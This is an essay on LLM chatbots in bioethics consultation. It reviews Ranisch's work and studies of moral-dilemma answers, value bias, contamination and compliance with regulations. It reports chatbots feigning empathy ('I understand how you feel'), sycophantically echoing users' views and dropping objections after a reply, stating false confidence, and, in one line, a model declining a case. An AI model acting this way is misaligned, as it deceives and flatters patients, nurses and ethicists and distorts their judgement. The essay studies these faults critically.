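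Ranisch and Haltaufderheide use the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between two kinds of deception. In "external state deception", a system misleads people about the world, for instance about the capital of Australia. In "superficial state deception", it suggests that it has abilities or feelings that it lacks. The reminders and phrases such as "I understand how you feel" belong to the second kind. They think such phrases may be harmless in casual conversation. In care, however, people may expect what Danaher calls "thick relations", with norms of trust, honesty and loyalty, and a false promise there amounts to a kind of betrayal.

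In ethics, the equivalent might be "I have carefully weighed both sides". A colleague who says this is reporting an effort, but the same sentence from a chatbot is no evidence that it weighed anything. Trained ethicists are probably harder to mislead this way than care-home residents, but families and ward staff would use an ethics chatbot too. The difference between English and German also means that a hospital in Potsdam could not rely on tests of such a chatbot in English.

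*Mind the Trap: Humanization, Techno-Moral Change and the Ethics of Conversational AI* (2026) pairs humanization with techno-moral change in its subtitle. Ranisch is very probably one of its authors, since the research site JoVE lists it alongside several of his papers in its entry for Burmeister, Ranisch and Brand (2021). Humanization means treating or describing AI in human terms. *What ethical AI and robots could mean* gives the example of a chatbot that "listens without judgement", a phrase that describes a pattern of conversation, not a moral capacity. Techno-moral change is the effect of technology on people's moral beliefs and practices. The two could easily combine in a hospital, where staff used to software that "listens" at any hour may come to expect quick reassurance from ethics consultation too, and think less of a consultant who asks awkward questions.

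### Agreement and confidence

People who humanise a chatbot may trust its moral advice more. The Ethics Centre's *Machine without a ghost* warns that users may mistake a chatbot for a moral agent with a conscience. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, displays of confidence and personalised viewpoints are among the cues that make a model seem more human, particularly when it gives moral advice.

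In a July 2026 interview with the University of Potsdam, Ranisch said that models have "no sense of truth" and warned that users can get "wonderfully carried away" when a model echoes their views. Chatbots also sound fluent and confident when they are wrong, so users struggle to tell when to rely on them. But he counts it as a strength that many people find the answers empathetic and easy to understand, sometimes more so than a doctor's.

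He was talking about health advice, but the same tendencies could affect the feeding-tube case. The son tells a chatbot that his mother has stopped eating and asks whether a tube would be right. A nurse tells it that the woman is refusing food and asks whether to respect that. An agreeable model may support them both, so that each arrives at the meeting with a well-worded argument for what they already believed, without having heard the other side. The meeting may then be harder than it would have been without the chatbot.

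An ethicist working alone has a similar problem if a model keeps suggesting principles that fit the ethicist's first reaction. Reflective equilibrium will then produce a coherent result, but only because nothing challenged that reaction. Bad moral advice may never come to light, whereas bad medical advice may be discovered when the patient gets worse. Warnings may not help much, because users do not always see agreement as a problem. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, found that people sometimes accepted exaggerated agreement and biased framing as ordinary assistance.

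### Would a better machine be acceptable?

Developers might reduce flattery and false confidence, but this would still leave open whether a machine that gave good advice would be acceptable. Ranisch and Meier (2026), in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy*, trace this older question to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum presented ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist and that many regard as the first chatbot. He meant the imitation as a parody. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who knew Weizenbaum, published a program for real therapy in the same year and imagined computers treating several hundred patients an hour.

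Weizenbaum thought this immoral even if it helped patients, because a computer should not take over a function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding and love". Colby cared about whether patients benefited, and thought that rejecting a technology that could help them was itself immoral. Ranisch and Meier call the two positions "human exceptionalism" and "computational pragmatism". They argue that today's debate repeats these positions, and they do not side with either.

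Both positions have problems in bioethics. Colby could ask whether patients got better, but there is no comparable measure of a good ethics recommendation, so a pragmatist has trouble showing that the machine works. Weizenbaum's objection is strongest when consultation means helping a family and a care team understand each other. It is much weaker when a model is used to look for gaps in a journal article, since no one expects respect or love from that exchange.

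### The case for a model that disagrees

An LLM can also improve people's reasoning by challenging it. *Reasons in the Loop*, a commentary on Salloch and Eriksen by Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and two colleagues, considers what LLMs could contribute to co-reasoning in medicine. Ranisch's remark about truth is a weak argument against using a model this way, since the ethicist will test the model's objections anyway.

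Human critics have weaknesses too. Colleagues often share an outlook, and junior staff may hesitate to contradict a senior doctor. The Tübingen nurses were reluctant even to ask for a consultation. A nurse could try out an argument on a chatbot at night, long before the conflict becomes acute, and then present it to the team more clearly.

This only works if the model's objections hold up when users reply. If its output shifts to agreement after the first reply, users may end up more confident than before, without better reasons. Ethicists can guard against this by writing down their own judgement first, describing the case in neutral words, and asking for the best argument on each side without revealing which side they favour. They should give no weight to the model's later agreement. If they change their minds, they should be able to say which argument persuaded them and defend it to the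 treatment team without citing the model.

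## Reviews and tests: how reliable the answers are and whose values they carry

How closely an ethicist needs to check a model's arguments depends on how often and in what ways the model goes wrong. Ranisch helped gather some early evidence on this, but it concerns medicine in general. Other researchers have since tested models directly on moral dilemmas.

### The 2024 review

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch (2024), in *The Ethics of ChatGPT in Medicine and Healthcare*, reviewed the literature on the ethics of LLMs in medicine. Their search in July 2023 returned 796 records. After removing duplicates and screening, they read 158 in full and kept 53 for the synthesis. Only 23 were original articles, and many of the others were letters, editorials or comments. A large share of the 53 had not gone through peer review. The review therefore shows what people hoped and feared in the first months after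 ChatGPT's release more than how well the models worked.

The 53 records covered four fields of use: clinical work (such as diagnosis), information and advice for patients, support for health professionals and researchers, and public health. Authors worried about bias, privacy, harm to patients and a lack of transparency. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch point out that these worries are familiar from older debates about AI. They see the tendency to produce false but convincing content as the distinctive problem of LLMs. They also report a concern that training texts come mostly from rich, English-speaking countries, which matters for ethics because moral views and laws differ between countries.

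Many authors asked for ethical guidelines and human oversight. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch agree, but think working out what counts as acceptable oversight is harder. They say this depends on how much the user knows, how much harm a mistake could do, how much uncertainty the setting can tolerate, and what the alternative to the model is. They compare the spread of LLMs to a "social experiment" because some risks appear only once many people use the technology, and they question whether all the current experimenting is necessary.

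They do not apply their criteria to bioethics, but doing so is easy. An experienced ethicist who asks for objections to a draft needs little oversight, but a nurse who asks for a verdict at night needs much more. The nurse's alternative, however, may be no advice at all.

### Emergencies and remembered answers

Ranisch also co-authored *ChatGPT, Can You Help Me Save My Child's Life?* (Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment for which five emergency physicians wrote 22 short cases, 20 of them about children. In one, a two-year-old playing with Lego suddenly cannot speak and holds her neck with both hands. The team gave each case three times to the standard ChatGPT of spring 2023 and three times to GPT-4, which produced 132 answers.

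The models named the right diagnosis in 124 answers (94 per cent), but gave correct first-aid instructions in only 83 (63 per cent). They reliably handled the emergency call in only 12 of the 22 cases, and in three cases they suggested treatments that only professionals should attempt. The team had set a standard of 95 per cent, but noted that human emergency call operators often miss it too.

In the University of Potsdam interview, Ranisch recalls that the results were good enough to make the team suspicious. The cases might have resembled textbook cases in the training data, a problem known as training-data contamination, and the chatbot might have reproduced memorised answers instead of assessing the situation. Bushuven and colleagues had already raised this problem in 2023 and had reworded standard scenarios to reduce it. When they also removed telltale phrases that parents would be unlikely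 to use, such as "barking cough", the models recognised croup only half the time. The drop suggests that the 94 per cent depended on how closely the cases followed the textbook, but it does not prove memorisation, because a doctor would also find the cases harder without those clues.

The same worry applies to ethics, because teachers of bioethics rely on a fairly small set of famous cases. In one, a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, and the standard answer is that a competent adult may refuse. A model that gives this answer may have reasoned about the case or may have repeated what many textbooks say. Researchers can test for this by changing a morally relevant detail. Suppose the patient has left the faith and wants the blood, but his brother objects. A model that is repeating the textbook answer might still recommend respecting the patient's refusal, even though this patient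 wants the transfusion.

Researchers led by Mount Sinai and Rabin Medical Center ran a test of this type, according to MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025). They altered well-known ethics scenarios, and the models sometimes missed the change and usually gave the familiar answer. This is a serious weakness for consultation, since staff often call an ethicist because some detail makes the standard answer doubtful.

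### Ethicists as judges

Researchers who test moral reasoning also have to decide what a right answer is. Balas and colleagues left this to six ethicists, who rated GPT-4's responses to eight vignettes on six measures and gave an average score of 4.1 out of 5. GPT-4 scored highest on technical clarity (4.7) and lowest on depth and acceptability (3.8 each). The ethicists found that GPT-4 could identify and explain the main issues but missed nuances and misapplied some principles. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno make roughly the same distinction in their reply, between a useful tool and an expert.

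The ethicists did not agree closely. Their inter-rater agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement, so a different panel of six might have produced a noticeably different average. High marks for clarity can also make a single overall score misleading, because an ethicist who wants help with a hard case needs depth more than good prose.

### Same dilemma, different models

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 dilemmas without designating correct answers. The dilemmas covered clinical practice, technology, research ethics and public health, and each ended in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. They gave each dilemma to five models, three times per model, and asked for an answer, a reason and a confidence score.

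| Model | "Yes" answers | Same answer in all three runs | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 100% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 100% | 0.80 |

Claude refused to answer one case, which left 59 for comparison. The models disagreed on 27 of them, but in 13 of those only Llama, a small model, differed from the rest. The other four models disagreed in 14 of the 59 cases, or about a quarter. This lower rate better reflects how much disagreement users of leading models would have found at the time.

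The five models disagreed about as often on cases the team had labelled "easy" as on those labelled "hard". They disagreed most on research ethics, splitting on seven of nine cases, but nine cases are too few to conclude much. Even when all five models answered "no", their main justifications differed materially in two of the seven cases sampled.

The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words, too short to include most of what a consultant would ask about. No trained bioethicist helped write them. The audit shows that the choice of model can change the recommendation, but not which recommendation was better.

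### One case: holding a patient involuntarily

Mitsuyama and colleagues report totals and do not show how the models split on any particular dilemma. A related study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), includes an example. It compared 12 models with 25 doctors in the United States on 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One dilemma is whether to hold a patient involuntarily in a psychiatric emergency. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and non-maleficence, because it may prevent harm, but violates autonomy and justice. The doctors were sharply divided, and so were the models.

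To find out what lies behind such choices, Chandak and colleagues score each option on each principle: +1 if the option promotes it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it violates it. They subtract one option's scores from the other's to get a difference, Δ, for each principle. Then they look for the weights, w, that best explain all of a model's choices:

log-odds of choosing the hold = w(autonomy) × Δ(autonomy) + w(beneficence) × Δ(beneficence) + w(non-maleficence) × Δ(non-maleficence) + w(justice) × Δ(justice)

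In the psychiatric case, Δ is positive for beneficence and non-maleficence and negative for autonomy and justice, so a decision-maker who gives autonomy a large weight will tend to reject the hold. The last step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Autonomy's share was 43.7 per cent for the doctors as a group, but 6.1 to 12.8 per cent for four of the models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro).

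A psychiatrist who consults only one of these four models will, other things being equal, get an answer that leans towards the hold. The answer will probably mention autonomy, since the models usually discussed values on both sides before choosing. Asking again will probably produce the same recommendation, because a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the cases. The psychiatrist will then have seen the main objection to the hold, but can't tell from the answers that many doctors and some other models treat it as decisive.

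This is an example of value bias, a systematic lean towards some moral positions that the user may not notice. The bias need not be extreme. The other eight models were no further from the doctors' overall profile than individual doctors typically were, and they differed from each other about as much as the doctors did. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor at the hospital, whereas if the hospital installs one model, the same bias affects every patient.

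Consulting several models would expose some of these differences. But Chandak and colleagues note that someone must choose the models and decide how to count their votes, and that those decisions also involve values.

The exact profiles are less reliable than the differences between models and doctors. When other doctors scored the options again, pairs of them gave the same score only 59 per cent of the time. With the new scores, just two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four principles, but the order of the models by distance from the doctors changed much less. It is therefore safer to conclude that GPT 5.2 differed from these doctors than that it ranked the principles in a particular order. Most of the doctors were from American academic hospitals, and a German panel might have weighed autonomy differently.

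Chandak and colleagues also ruled out compromise by writing the cases to avoid an obvious third option, so that the choices would be comparable. In practice, finding one is often the best thing a consultant can do, as with offering food by hand in the feeding-tube case.

### Regulations as the right answer

In reproductive medicine, researchers can judge models' answers against written rules. For *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to turn 168 articles from Chinese regulations into questions. After experts reviewed the questions, 986 remained, of which 80 were multiple-choice and 906 were open. The team gave them to eight models between July and September 2025. An open answer counted as unsafe if it contained false information, contradicted the regulations, encouraged something illegal or dangerous, or left out a necessary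 warning.

Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 22.5 per cent for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 to 71.25 per cent for Claude 3.7. The small DeepSeek model also had the highest rate of unsafe open answers, at 29.91 per cent, compared with 3.75 per cent for the full-size version. An automated scorer graded the open answers and was right about 88.5 per cent of the time, so small differences between the best models mean little, but the gap between the two DeepSeek versions is much larger.

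Some mistakes were strange. Several models gave different answers to two questions about the same rule, that no more than five women may conceive with one donor's sperm. One of the best models encouraged an infertile couple's plan to use sperm from the wife's brother and missed that the donor and the mother would be siblings.

Xu and colleagues conclude that all the models were poor at citing rules and showing empathy, but in their own figures the full-size DeepSeek model earned the citation mark in 736 of 906 answers. It scored only 21 for empathy, but an answer could earn that mark with a phrase such as "I understand how you feel". Ranisch and Haltaufderheide give the same phrase as an example of a system suggesting feelings it lacks, so a higher score would not necessarily mean a better adviser.

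Scoring answers against regulations gives a clear standard, but it measures compliance with current rules. A model that argued well that the limit of five women is too high or too low, as a bioethicist might, could still lose marks if it contradicted the rule. The test is more useful to a clinic checking whether a chatbot will mislead patients about Chinese law than to an ethicist asking whether the law is right.

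### Confusion and contested judgement

Meier compares the mistakes of GPT-4 with those of his own algorithm, METHAD. His GPT-4 example is a 2023 case in which a woman in labour refuses a caesarean section that doctors consider necessary for her and the baby. GPT-4 repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her refusal would be ethically the same whether only she was in danger or the baby was too. Meier thinks this fails to respect autonomy, because a competent patient may refuse treatment when only her own life is at risk.

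The first is a mistake on any moral view, since the case states what the woman wants. The second is more open to dispute, because an ethicist who thinks a pregnant woman may refuse surgery even when the baby is in danger would also treat the two situations alike, though for the opposite reason. Reviewers of a model's answers should distinguish between such errors, because they can correct a misreading by checking the case but have to argue about a moral judgement.

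METHAD also had trouble with refusals, in its case because the training cases included too few for it to learn that a competent refusal should prevail. In most of them, patients wanted the treatments that would help them, so the developers added more refusals. METHAD takes up to 20 numerical inputs, such as the patient's age and the risks of treatment, and returns a number between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). Its developers could inspect the weights it had learned, which makes a mistake easier to trace than in a chatbot, whose written justification may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. But users may find METHAD's bare number harder to discuss with a family.

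METHAD matched the judgement of human ethicists in 75 per cent of the cases it had not seen. Meier considers this good for a pilot study but far too low for use in a clinic, and he would leave real decisions to people for now.

### When the experts disagree

An agreement rate like 75 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often ethicists agree with each other. Suppose ten ethicists split six to four over the use of a feeding tube. A model can agree with at most 60 per cent of them, by siding with the majority. If it sides with the minority, it scores 40 per cent, although its position may be just as defensible.

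In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues had three models write and answer 1,248 multiple-choice questions, and gave a sample to 12 doctors. The doctors agreed with the models about as often (57.9 per cent) as with each other (55.9 per cent). The models agreed with one another more often, in 76.8 per cent of answers, and Soffer and colleagues suggest that this consistency could make them useful as consultants.

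Consistency across models is weak evidence of good judgement, because models learn from overlapping texts and can share a mistake. In a study described in the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test*, researchers asked five models about a patient who refuses robotic surgery, although the surgeon no longer trusts her own skill without the robot. All five counted conventional surgery as a legitimate option. The ethicist Kenneth Goodman disagreed and said the patient should accept the standard treatment or go to another hospital. With only one ethicist's opinion, we can't tell whether the models all applied today's norms to a future in which surgeons have lost their skills, as the researchers believe, or whether Goodman holds a minority view.

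Comparing a model's answers with those of experts works best on questions where nearly all experts agree. For example, a model that approves of using the wife's brother as a sperm donor is very probably wrong. Where experts are divided, the comparison can show that a model is an outlier, as Chandak and colleagues did with autonomy, but not that it is mistaken. Even experts who all agree can be wrong, as the long history of the Tuskegee study shows.

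### What may have changed by late 2026

None of these studies covers the leading models of December 2026. Ranisch's emergency test, the panel's ratings and Meier's caesarean case all concern models from 2023. The audit used mostly models from 2025, and some of the models in the reproductive study were already old when the team tested them.

The error rates are the findings most likely to be out of date. Larger models did far better than small ones on the Chinese regulations, and a current model may well not confuse a patient's wishes with her doctors' advice. Meier's observation that chatbots often avoid a definite recommendation may also be out of date. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99 per cent of responses still recommended one option, although the prompt told the model to act as an experienced doctor.

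Value bias is less likely to disappear as models improve, because a more capable model still has to weigh autonomy against preventing harm and has no agreed weighting to learn. However, the size and direction of the bias can change with each version, so a hospital cannot assume that a new version has the same bias as an older one.

Contamination may become a bigger problem, because later models may have trained on the dilemmas from the audit and the study by Chandak and colleagues. Both sets are public, and the second includes the doctors' anonymised answers. Both studies also used only English. A hospital in Brandenburg that wants to test a new model would learn more by using its own anonymised cases, in German, and changing a decisive detail in some of them to see whether the recommendation changes.
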